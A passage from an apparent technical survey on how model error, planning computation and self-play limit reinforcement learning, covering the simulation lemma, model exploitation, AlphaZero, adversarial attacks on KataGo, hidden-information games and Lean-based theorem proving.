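A gap of 990 is impossible when values range from 0 to 100. The original proof lets the model misplace a fresh δ at every step, so that after enough steps it has misplaced more than 100% of the probability. Lobel and Parr instead track the probability on which the model and the world still agree, which is at least (1−δ)ᵗ after *t* steps. That part earns the same reward in both, and the rest differs by at most 1 per step. Adding up the discounted differences gives

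D ≤ 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−δ)).

A machine that can break shows that this bound can't be improved. Suppose the machine yields a reward of 1 per step, the discount factor is 0.99, and each step carries a 1% chance of permanent breakdown that the model leaves out. The machine's value is 100 under the model but 50.3 in reality. The breakdowns have the same effect as lowering the discount factor to about 0.98, which halves the horizon.

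### Whether errors compound

Learned models have a reputation for compounding errors. *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) says that the loss grows with the square of the horizon, and that some programs therefore simulate fewer than ten steps at a time in a learned model. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) argues that the loss grows only linearly.

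Both readings are consistent with the simulation lemma. Luo and colleagues measure the loss in units of reward, while Jiang measures it against the largest possible value, which grows with the horizon. With δ at 0.001, the lemma allows a gap of 0.09 out of a maximum value of 10 (0.9%) at γ = 0.9, and 9.9 out of 100 (9.9%) at γ = 0.99, where the horizon is ten times longer. Jiang adds that almost every method that learns from single steps does at least this badly, and that popular model-free methods often do worse.

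Jiang suggests that the bad reputation comes from how programmers measure the one-step error. They usually train a model to minimise the distance between the predicted and actual next state, but a small distance does not imply a small δ. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) gives an example. Suppose the real process moves a quantity up or down by 1.00 at random, and the model moves it up or down by 1.01. Each prediction is off by only 0.01, but from a given starting point the model never predicts a state that can really come next. So δ is 1, its maximum, and the simulation lemma gives no useful guarantee.

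Distances can also grow exponentially. If the one-step distance is at most Δ, Asadi and colleagues prove that after *n* steps it is at most

Δ(1 + K + K² + ⋯ + Kⁿ⁻¹),

where K is the largest factor by which a single step can push two nearby states apart. With K = 0.9 the total never exceeds 10Δ, however long the simulation runs. With K = 1.1 the limit after 50 steps is already 1,164Δ. The pinball machine, where each bounce multiplies an error by about five, has a limit of 61 million Δ after 12 bounces.

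Whether a small distance is good enough depends on how smoothly value changes with the state. Jiang points to linear control problems, such as keeping a simple mechanical system near a target, where nearby states have nearly the same value, so minimising distance makes sense. Distance is a less reliable measure for images. Jiang cites Erik Talvitie's 2017 finding that models trained on raw pixels easily produce pictures that the real system could never show, after which their errors often accumulate badly. A long horizon is a problem for any method, but much of the trouble with learned models probably comes from a one-step error that affects value more than its distance suggests.

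### Planning error and model error

The simulation lemma compares one policy in two worlds. An agent that plans in a model has a different question, which is how much worse its chosen policy does in the real world than the best policy would. Call the best real policy π* and the agent's policy π̂. Lobel and Parr, like Chen and colleagues, split the loss by adding and subtracting the values in the model:

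V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The middle bracket compares two policies within the model, so it is at most the planning error. Each outer bracket compares the model with the world for one policy, so it is at most D by the simulation lemma. The total loss is therefore at most 2D plus the planning error.

More computation reduces the planning error but does not change D. Agarwal and colleagues prove a sharper bound for models learned from samples. The loss is at most ε + 9e/(1−γ), where the number of samples determines ε, and *e* is the planning error. In the billion-sample example, 150 passes of value iteration bring 9e/(1−γ) below 0.003, while ε is still 0.1. A thousand times more computation would hardly change the total. Halving ε would take another three billion samples.

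A fixed model thus limits how far computation can reduce the loss. As computing power grows, the agent's policy approaches the best policy for the model, and more computation can't change that policy's real value. The gambler with the wrong die had already reached this limit.

The floor can also be zero, because model error causes a loss only if it changes a decision. If the real die showed a six 16.2% of the time, the gambler's simulator would still be wrong, but the bet would still be profitable and the gambler would rightly take it.

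### Why optimisation finds the model's mistakes

A model's average error can be a poor guide to its error on the policy the planner chooses. Agarwal and colleagues point out that this policy depends on the same random samples as the model, so its score in the model is a biased estimate of its real value. The planner chose the policy for its high score, which could be high because the policy is good or because the model overestimates its value.

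Suppose that 100 policies are each worth 10, and that the model's estimates of their value have independent errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 12.5 on average, but the policy the planner picks will still be worth only 10. With 10,000 such policies, the highest estimate rises to about 13.9 on average, and the chosen policy is still worth 10. If one of the 100 policies is instead worth 12, the planner will still pick a policy worth 10 about two times in three, because errors make that policy's estimate higher.

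Model exploitation occurs when an optimised policy scores well in a model by using the model's mistakes. It gets worse when the errors are concentrated in states that the data do not cover. A learned model is most accurate in the states that the data-gathering policy visited, but an optimised policy goes wherever the predicted reward is highest.

One of Jiang's examples shows how extreme this can become. An agent chooses left or right H times in a row. In the real world only the final choice matters, and the reward is 1 for left and 0 for right. The learned model predicts the same rewards, except that it predicts 100 for choosing right every time. If H is 30 and the data come from random choices, that sequence turns up about once in a billion attempts, so the model's average error over random sequences is less than one ten-millionth. But a planner that searches the model thoroughly will pick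 that sequence because its predicted reward is the highest, and will get 0 when it could have had 1. A planner that tried only a few thousand random sequences would almost certainly have got the 1.

Jiang built the example to criticise a training method that checks only a model's predicted rewards. Checking the predicted states would quickly show that this model is wrong, because it has a separate state for every history of choices, while the real world has only one state at each step.

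Optimisation does much less harm when the agent has the same number of samples for every action in every state, and the billion-sample figure already allows for that harm. This was hard to prove because the learned values and the learned rule depend on the same data. Agarwal and colleagues solved this by altering a copy of the learned model. In the copy, they replaced the samples for one state with a fixed reward that repeats forever, so the copy's values do not depend on those samples and ordinary statistics apply. With the right reward, the copy has the same optimal values as the learned model, and a grid of possible rewards includes one that is close enough. The argument works for each state in turn, and it shows that choosing the best policy raises the number of samples needed by only a logarithmic factor.

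Exploitation seems dangerous mainly where samples are missing or where the simulator has an error that more runs cannot reveal. Roboticists often randomize a simulator's settings during training, partly so that a policy cannot rely on any one error.

### Errors in predicted states and in predicted rewards

Programs such as Dreamer train a policy entirely inside a learned model, which predicts rewards as well as next states. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, extend the result of Asadi and colleagues to this case. They prove that the gap between a policy's value in the model and in the world is at most

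ε_rew/(1−γ) + ε_dyn × γL_r(1+L_π) / ((1−γ)(1−γL_f(1+L_π))).

ε_rew is the largest error in a predicted reward, and ε_dyn is the largest distance between a predicted and an actual next state. The three L's are Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast an output can change with its input. L_f applies to the next state, L_r to the reward and L_π to the policy's action.

With γ = 0.9, L_r = 1, L_π = 1 and L_f = 0.5, the bound multiplies reward errors by 10 and state errors by 180. Reducing L_f to 0.25 lowers the multiplier for state errors to 33, because nearby states then converge faster and small errors fade. Timor and colleagues conclude that a good internal representation should make the learned functions smooth, as long as the smoothing does not increase ε_dyn enough to outweigh the smaller multiplier. The theorem holds only if γL_f(1+L_π) is below 1, which excludes systems like pinball,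 where errors grow much faster than discounting shrinks them.

Separate terms make it possible to ask how a developer should divide a budget between observing transitions and obtaining reward labels, which may require a human expert. Suppose each error falls as a power of the number of samples, with ε_dyn proportional to N_dyn^−a and ε_rew to N_rew^−b. At the best division, one more dollar lowers the bound by the same amount whichever kind of sample it buys. This gives

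N_dyn/N_rew = (a/b) × M × (c_rew/c_dyn) × (ε_dyn/ε_rew),

where the c's are the costs per sample and M is the bound's multiplier for state errors divided by its multiplier for reward errors (18 in the example with L_f = 0.5). Cheaper labels shift the budget towards labels. So does a shorter horizon, since wrong states then have less time to do damage.

Timor and colleagues estimated the exponents by training small networks to imitate an artificial environment. They found *a* = 0.11 for the state error and *b* = 0.96 for the reward error, which means that halving the state error takes about 545 times as much data, while halving the reward error takes only about twice as much. Part of the reason may be that the network has to predict many numbers for a state but only one for a reward. The exponents are at best a rough guide to other systems, because they come from average squared errors in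 one environment, whereas the theorem uses worst-case errors.

Reward labels can be noisy or biased. Timor and colleagues analyse REINFORCE, a standard method that adjusts a policy towards the actions that preceded high rewards. Adding simulated runs averages out random noise in the rewards but usually does not reduce a systematic bias.

Timor and colleagues also tested the bound on value gaps in 525 artificial problems. It held in all of them, but the actual gap was typically about 65 times smaller than the bound (29 times in the 375 standard control problems and 286 times in the 150 purely synthetic ones). The bound was almost exact in a few cases, so dividing it by 65 would make it fail there. The budget rule did worse. When they filled in the Lipschitz constants, it typically missed the best ratio in the control problems by a factor of about 2,000. Using each problem's actual sensitivities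 instead brought the typical error down to about 5% in a separate set of nonlinear test problems. But measuring those sensitivities means re-evaluating the policy in many slightly altered models, which may be impractical for a large system.

### Limits of worst-case bounds

A worst-case bound has to hold for the hardest problem that fits its assumptions, and most real problems are easier. If every action has one fixed result, as in chess, one sample of each state-action pair is enough to learn the whole rule, and the example needs 10,000 samples instead of a billion. The theorem also treats each state as unrelated to the others, but a physicist who knows a law except for the value of one constant can learn about every state from measurements in a few of them.

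Some bounds are too loose to be useful in practice. Luo and colleagues present a version of the simulation lemma for models that are accurate on average over the recorded data. Their bound adds a penalty for every departure from the policy that gathered the data. With γ = 0.99, keeping this penalty below 10 out of 100 means that if the old policy took an action 50% of the time, the new one can take it at most 50.025% of the time. If programs had to stay within this limit, they could hardly improve their policies at all, yet they do improve them in learned models.

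The bounds also take the size of the model error as given, but measuring it requires observation. To be 95% confident that a simulator has not left out a breakdown with a probability above 1 in 1,000, an engineer has to run about 3,000 real trials without seeing one. Those trials cover only one action in one state. Unless there is reason to think other states behave the same way, the engineer has to repeat the trials for each of them.

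## Experiments with self-play in games

When a program has a game's exact rules, its only errors come from planning, so researchers can use games to measure what computation achieves by itself. They can give a program more computing power, change nothing else, and count how many more games it wins. Self-play has produced programs far stronger than any human at chess, Go and, more recently, Stratego. It has also produced a champion Go program that loses to an opponent amateurs can beat, and programs that cooperate very well with copies of themselves but badly with people.

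### How AlphaZero learns from its own games

AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a search procedure. The network takes a board position *s* and outputs a list **p** of probabilities, one for each legal move, and a number *v* between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win) that estimates the result of the game. The network's adjustable numbers, θ, start at random values, so both outputs are useless at first. Silver and colleagues improve the outputs by repeating five steps.

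1. The program runs 800 simulations from the current position. Each one follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the search has not visited before. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds *v* to the running average of every move on the way there.
2. The program counts how many simulations began with each legal move. These counts, as shares of the total, form a second list of probabilities, **π**. It picks its move at random in these proportions, then does the same for the other side.
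3. When the game ends, the rules give the result *z*.
4. The program stores every position of the game together with its **π** and *z*.
5. Training adjusts θ so that **p** moves towards **π** and *v* moves towards *z*. The next games use the adjusted network.

Within a simulation, the program favours moves that have done well so far, that the network considers likely, and that it has seldom tried. AlphaGo Zero, its predecessor, scored each move by

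Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the move's average result so far, P is the network's probability for it, *n* is the number of simulations that have tried it, N is the number for all moves together, and *c* is a constant. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and their average results are 0.1, 0.3 and −0.2. With *c* at 1.5, the 800 simulations divide into about 115, 678 and 7. The network preferred the first move, but the search gives 85% of its visits to the second.

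Training then minimises the loss

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + λ‖θ‖².

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player went on to win, this term is 0.64. The second term penalises disagreement with the search. This term is 1.11 in the example, and would fall to 0.46 if the network's probabilities matched the visit counts exactly. The third term discourages extreme values of θ.

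The loop works because the search plays better than the network alone. The search uses the rules to work out where a move leads, and the network is then trained to produce the same result without searching. The next search starts from better estimates and looks further ahead. The program also adds random noise to the network's probabilities for the first move of each search, so that it sometimes tries a move the network had rated as very unlikely.

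A program learns most from games that either side could win. If one side wins 99.9% of the time, the result carries 0.011 bits of information on average, compared with 1 bit for an even game without draws. A beginner who plays only grandmasters will lose every game, so the results don't show which of the beginner's moves were better. A program that plays a copy of itself always has an even match, because the copy improves at the same rate. AlphaGo Zero replaced the player that generated its games only when a new version won more than 55% of games against it. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used its latest network.

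### The 2017 results and the value of human games

AlphaZero trained separately on each game for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions, or about 2.9 billion positions per game. Silver and colleagues used almost all their hardware to generate experience, with 5,000 specialised chips playing the games and only 64, of a newer type, training the network on them.

| Game | Training games | Training time | Program it overtook, and when | Result of a 100-game match |
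| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish, after 4 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo, in under 2 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, after 8 hours | 60 wins and 40 losses against AlphaGo Zero |

In the match, AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, but compensated by looking at far fewer bad moves. Chess programmers objected that the conditions handicapped Stockfish, which had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions and a fixed minute for each move. DeepMind ran a longer match under conditions closer to a tournament's and published the results in *Science* in 2018. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games and lost 6.

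The original AlphaGo's network first learned to predict the moves of strong human players from about 30 million positions, then improved through self-play. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals, four games to one. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, recalls that experts had expected such a win to take at least another ten years.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, used no human games. After three days of self-play, it beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games alone. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught one played better within 24 hours of training.

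The human games saved AlphaGo some computation because people had already calculated some of the answers, but the games gave it no facts that it couldn't have worked out from the rules of Go. In contrast, the protein structures used to train AlphaFold were measurements of the world.

### Trading training for search

A program can use computing power to train before a game or to search during it, and both affect how well it plays. DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games for every one lost.

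*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far computation during training and computation during play can replace each other. Jones used Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Hex has simple rules and works on boards of any size, and another program, MoHex, plays it perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9. Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. The whole project took about 500 hours of training on ordinary graphics cards.

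Over most of the range, ten times more training computation added about 500 Elo points. A program with twice its opponent's computation won about two thirds of the games. Jones points out that a much simpler contest gives the same odds, though this may be a coincidence. If each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the highest number wins, the player with twice as many draws wins two thirds of the time.

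On the 9 × 9 board, ten times as much training let a program reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the search, until the search was down to a single position. Suppose that rate held everywhere, and that T is the compute used for training and R is the compute used for all the search the program will ever do. R is then proportional to T^−1.18, since the logarithm of 15 to base 10 is 1.18, and the total, T + R, is smallest when T is 1.18 times R. Training should therefore get slightly more than half of the total compute, however many games the program will play. For 100 times as many games, the total is smallest when the program trains about 8 times as much and searches about a twelfth as much in each game.

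The computation needed for perfect play rose about sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and column. A single graphics card took just under three hours to reach perfect play on the 9 × 9 board. By the same trend, the card would need six days for the common 11 × 11 board and nearly 100,000 years for a 19 × 19 one.

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero-style programs for the board games Connect Four and Pentago. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes their results for training computation as similar to Jones's. Neumann and Gros suggest that, if Go and chess follow the same pattern, DeepMind could have produced stronger programs in the same training time by using networks up to a hundred times larger. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fits a different curve to the effect of search during play,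 but it uses Jones's data, so it does not test the exchange rate independently.

### How a weak player beats KataGo

KataGo, a free program that learns much as AlphaZero does, was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo.

The attacker started from a random network and played against frozen copies of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, so it learned to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. During search, it predicted KataGo's replies by running KataGo's network, which it could do for any position without seeing the network's weights. A random network would have lost every game to the finished KataGo and learned little, so Wang and colleagues began with early, weaker versions and moved to stronger ones as the attacker improved.

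The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo used little or no search, and a simple rule against early passing stopped it completely. Wang and colleagues then repeated the training against KataGo with this rule added. The new attacker lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

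The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a superhuman setting. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer. Training the attacker took 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The attacker otherwise plays so badly that amateurs beat it. One of its creators, a Go expert, learned its strategy from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without computer help.

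KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of training games (at first 0.08%) from ring positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but it started winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and two further defences. One defence trained attacker and defender against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer.

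| Defence | Attacker | Positions searched per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (2022) | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Ring positions in training (May 2023) | Ring attack, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | New attack that tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training (May 2024) | Attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
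| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer network | Ring attack, trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The newly trained attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the defender searched 4,096 positions per move. But every defence lost to some new attacker, and most of the reliable attacks were variations on the ring, which a novice can learn to handle from a short explanation.

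Because the transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play itself. Two copies with the same habits may almost never build a large ring, so the network would get little training in judging one. The attack resembles model exploitation, except that it exploits errors in KataGo's policy rather than in a model of the game.

This weakness does not make Go information-limited, because every ring position follows from the rules and the attackers found the weakness by computation. But self-play uses its computation on the positions it produces, so a program can generate 20 million games without learning much about other positions.

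### Games with hidden cards or pieces

When players hide cards or pieces from each other, a position no longer has a value of its own. A small betting game shows why. Two players have each put a dollar into the pot. The first draws a card that is equally likely to win or lose, and may bet two more dollars. If the first player bets, the second, who can't see the card, must match the bet or give up the pot.

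If the first player never bets on a losing card, the second player folds to every bet, so the winning cards earn nothing extra. Betting on every losing card also fails, because the second player then always calls. The best policy is to bet on every winning card and half of the losing ones. One bet in three is then a bluff, and the second player, who risks two dollars to win four, gains nothing on average by calling. The right move with a losing card therefore depends on what the first player would have done with a winning card. A search that starts from the actual cards, as AlphaZero's starts from the actual board, doesn't consider that other card.

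One solution is to redefine each position in the search as a "public belief state", which consists of what everyone has seen plus the probability of each hidden card given how the players behave. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that a network needs these probabilities as an input because the public events alone do not determine a value. With this change, AlphaZero's combination of a network and a search can be used again. Another method, counterfactual regret minimisation, keeps a running total of how much better each alternative would have done at each decision, and shifts play towards those with the highest totals. According to *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a variant of this method solved two-player hold'em poker with fixed bet sizes.

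Slumbot, winner of the 2018 computer poker championship, is a common yardstick for programs that play two-player no-limit hold'em. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) reports that a self-play program beat it by 19.4 big blinds (the larger compulsory bet) per 100 hands over 150,000 hands in 2022. A strong professional wins about 5 per 100 against ordinary opposition. The company behind the benchmark sells the program and calls it the strongest there is. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) describes a much simpler program that uses very little poker knowledge. After four days of self-play, it played 900,000 hands against Slumbot and came out even, within the margin of error.

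Belief states work in hold'em because an opponent can hold only 1,326 different hands. Stratego, a board game in which each side secretly arranges 40 pieces, has more than 10^33 possible arrangements. DeepMind's DeepNash, published in 2022, plays Stratego without search. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that it reached third place among the players of an online Stratego site.

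*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ataraxos, which beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player ever, by 15 wins to 1 with 4 draws. Training cost a few thousand dollars. It took 163 million games, about a thirtieth as many as DeepNash, and roughly 1/500 of DeepNash's computing cost.

Ordinary self-play tends to cycle between strategies in such games. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if one copy plays rock too often, the other learns to play paper, the first then learns to play scissors, and so on. Ataraxos reduces this cycling by pulling its policy towards random play, strongly at first and less later, and by updating the policy in smaller steps as the pull weakens. A second network learns from the finished program's own games to guess the hidden pieces. Before each move, the program draws many possible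 arrangements of those pieces from this network, plays each candidate move forward under them, and shifts its policy towards the moves that do best.

General methods like this may also be better than the specialised ones researchers long preferred. MIT EECS's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* describes a comparison on five games with up to 30 billion states. The researchers measured exploitability, or how badly a policy does against its toughest possible opponent. Policy gradient methods, which make moves that lead to wins more likely, were less exploitable than methods based on game theory.

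Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly in a game as large as Stratego. Niemeijer had 20 games over three weeks to look for a weakness, and he knew that Ataraxos would not adapt. That is a serious test, but it could still have missed a weakness. Strong players used KataGo for about three years before a trained attacker found the ring exploit.

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, used plain self-play and no human games to train a program for an online war game where players see only their own territory and its edges. After seven days on four graphics processors, the program beat the two strongest human players, 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. A random policy almost never finds the enemy's base, so they began training with the bases two to six cells apart and moved them further apart as the program improved.

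Straka and colleagues had to rebuild the rules of a game that runs on someone else's server. To check their simulator, they replayed 10,000 real games in it and found that every cell matched on every turn. The developers needed these games to confirm that their rules were exact, but the program did not need them.

### Why a two-player contest needs no facts about the opponent

Ataraxos beat Niemeijer without having seen a human game, and its guesses about hidden pieces assumed that he arranged them as it would. This works because Stratego is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every finite game of this kind

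max_x min_y u(x, y) = min_y max_x u(x, y),

where *u* is the first player's average result and *x* and *y* are the two players' policies, which may include random choices. The left side is what the first player can guarantee against the worst possible opponent. The right side is the limit to which the second player can hold the first. Since they are equal, each player has a policy that secures this result whatever the other does. Calculating that policy requires only the rules.

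In rock-paper-scissors, the safe policy is to choose each option at random a third of the time, which breaks even on average against any opponent. Against someone who always plays rock, this policy still only breaks even, while a player who knows the opponent's habit can win every time. Self-play therefore does not need facts about opponents if the aim is to avoid losing on average, but it does if the aim is to win as much as possible. The break-even guarantee also holds only for the exact policy, and KataGo shows that a superhuman approximation can be far from it.

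In cooperative games, self-play does not guarantee good play with a new partner. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and crash otherwise. Two copies of a program playing together will settle on one side by chance and then pass safely every time. But a program that learned to keep left will crash every time it meets a partner that learned to keep right. It can work out from the rules that both conventions are equally good, but no amount of computation will reveal which one its partner uses, even though that is only one bit of information.

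The guarantee also no longer holds when there is a third player. If three players divide a dollar by majority vote, any two can agree to leave out the third, so how well a policy does depends on whom the others side with. This matters less in games that leave little room for alliances, such as poker. Pluribus, a successor to the poker program Libratus, learned six-player poker by self-play and beat professionals in 2019.

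### Playing with people

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Ataraxos also holds the record in this game, but such records measure how well copies of a program play together, and a program that scores well with its copies can score poorly with other partners. In 2020, Hengyuan Hu and colleagues found that two copies of a self-play program scored about 24 of the 25 possible points, while programs from separate training runs of the same method averaged about 2.5 when paired. Each training run had produced its own code, such as using a colour hint to mean "play your newest card", and the codes did not match.

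Hu and colleagues improved this by training each program with a partner that saw the colours in a shuffled order. Codes that depended on a particular colour stopped working, so the program had to find conventions that any partner might reach independently. With human partners, this program averaged about 16 points, compared with about 9 for an ordinary self-play program. The method needed only the rules of the game to remove the arbitrary conventions, but it did not remove all the differences between a program and a person.

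Diplomacy allows a cleaner comparison because it has two-player and seven-player versions. Each player commands a European power, all players reveal their orders at once, and an attack usually needs support from a neighbour's armies. In 2021, Anton Bakhtin and three colleagues at Facebook trained a program called DORA from scratch, in a form of the game without messages between players. DORA became superhuman in the two-player version. The same method also produced a capable seven-player program, but one DORA playing with six programs trained on human games scored less than an equal share, and one of those programs playing with six DORAs scored even less. The seven-player game evidently has several stable ways to play, and self-play found one that people do not use.

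Bakhtin and colleagues then added human data. They first trained a network to imitate people's moves, which gives each action *a* a probability τ(a). Self-play then looks for a policy π that maximises the expected result minus a penalty, λ times a standard measure of how far π departs from τ. The solution is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ),

where Q(a) is the action's estimated value. Suppose people choose one move 90% of the time and another 10%, and the second is worth 0.1 more. With λ at 0.1, the program plays the second move 23% of the time. With λ at 0.01, it does so almost always. A large λ thus gives a model of human-like players, and a small one gives a stronger player that still expects the others to behave like people. Bakhtin and colleagues entered two versions of the resulting program, Diplodocus, in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human players. By an Elo-style rating, they finished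 first and third.

Experiments with a cooking game based on the video game Overcooked suggest that there are remedies other than recorded human play. Two cooks share a small kitchen and score points for each soup they deliver. In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues at Berkeley found that programs trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves. When paired with a model of human play, however, they did much worse than programs trained to work with such a model. The pattern was similar but weaker when the partners were real people.

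Two years later, DJ Strouse and colleagues at DeepMind trained a program with a population of self-play partners, including early versions that still played badly. The program used no human data, yet it scored higher with human partners than one trained on a model of human play, and people preferred working with it. Training with varied partners probably taught it to adjust to what the other cook was doing. It still had to observe its partner, but it could do so during the game.

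## Experiments in mathematics and code, where a program checks the answer

Proving a theorem requires no observation of the outside world. Theorems follow from axioms, and a computer can check each step of a proof, so computation should limit mathematics much as it limits chess. AI systems went from school Olympiad problems in 2024 to the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Code is nearly as convenient, because a computer can run a program and test what it does, but the tests usually cover only part of what the programmer wants.

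### How a proof checker takes the place of a game's rules

Lean is a programming language for writing formal proofs, in which software checks every step down to the foundations of mathematics (Hales, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, 2026). Lean's library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can cite.

Proving a theorem in Lean is like playing a one-player game. The state is the facts available so far and the goals still to prove. An action is a command that changes a goal, and Lean returns either the new state or an error message. Suppose the goal is to show that *n*² is even whenever *n* is even. The first command writes *n* as 2*k*, so the goal becomes showing that (2*k*)² is even. The second gives 2*k*² as half of (2*k*)², which leaves the equation (2*k*)² = 2 × 2*k*² to prove. The third proves the equation by algebra, and the proof is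 complete because no goals remain.

Lean therefore provides exact rules, a fully visible state and a score that follows from the rules. The rules are exact only if the software implements them correctly, and in 2026 Lean's developers had to fix a soundness bug, the kind of flaw that can cause Lean to accept a false proof. In principle, a program could prove any provable theorem by trying every sequence of commands, but with 30 plausible commands at each step, there are about 3.5 × 10²⁹ sequences of 20 steps. Kurt Gödel also showed in 1931 that any consistent axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leave some statements neither provable nor refutable, so a search for a proof or refutation of one of these would never end.

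Checking an answer can take far less computation than finding it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes open problems that come with a program for checking proposed solutions. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A computer can check a proposed grid with about 150 million multiplications, which takes under a second, but there are roughly 10^134,000 possible grids.

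AlphaZero trained against a copy of itself, so its opponent was evenly matched. Lean provides no such opponent, and a theorem's difficulty doesn't adjust to the skill of the program trying to prove it. If a program fails at every attempt, each attempt gets the same score, and the scores don't show which one came closest. The program needs a series of problems that starts easy and gets harder, which the axioms don't supply.

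### AlphaProof's million problems

Google DeepMind built AlphaProof by adapting AlphaZero's method to Lean, as Hubert, Mehta and colleagues describe in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). People supplied the problems, and AlphaProof worked out the proofs.

1. They trained a network on mathematical text and code, and then on about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib.
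2. A version of Gemini, Google's language model, translated about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, so most problems received many different translations.
3. AlphaProof searched for a proof or a disproof of each statement. The network suggested commands and estimated how many steps remained.
4. Lean checked the results, and the network trained on the successes. The improved network could then solve harder statements.

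A command can split a goal into several subgoals, all of which AlphaProof has to prove. It values the resulting state by the hardest subgoal. If one subgoal needs three more steps and another needs seven, the state counts as seven steps from the end.

A wrong translation is still useful for practice. If the translator turns a true theorem into a false statement, AlphaProof can learn by disproving it, because Lean checks the proof only against the statement as written. AlphaProof could therefore train on 80 million statements that nobody had checked against the originals.

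When a problem remained too hard for AlphaProof, a language model wrote many variants of it, including simpler cases and generalisations. AlphaProof trained on these while continuing to attempt the original. Each variant it solved changed the network slightly, until in some cases it could solve the original.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. Google DeepMind (2024) combined it with AlphaGeometry 2, a geometry program that solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants get nine hours in total. People translated the competition problems into Lean by hand because a mistranslation, though harmless in training, would have meant answering the wrong question.

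### Models that set their own problems

*Absolute Zero* is a training method that removes the supply of human problems as well. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single language model both proposes short programming tasks and solves them, and a computer supplies the correct answers by running the code. Each task involves a program, an input and an output, and hides one of the three. Take a program that doubles the numbers in a list and adds them up:

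- In deduction, the model sees the program and the input 1, 2, 3, and has to predict the output, 12.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output 12, and has to find an input that produces it, such as a list containing only 6.
- In induction, it sees several inputs with their outputs and has to write the program.

Before accepting a task, the computer checks that the code runs, is safe and gives the same output each time. The solver earns a reward for correct answers. The proposer earns more for harder tasks, but nothing for a task that the solver always fails or always gets right.

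The training started from a single program that returns its input unchanged. It raised a seven-billion-parameter coding model's average on three coding benchmarks from 56.6% to 61.6% and its average on six mathematics benchmarks from 23.9% to 39.1%.

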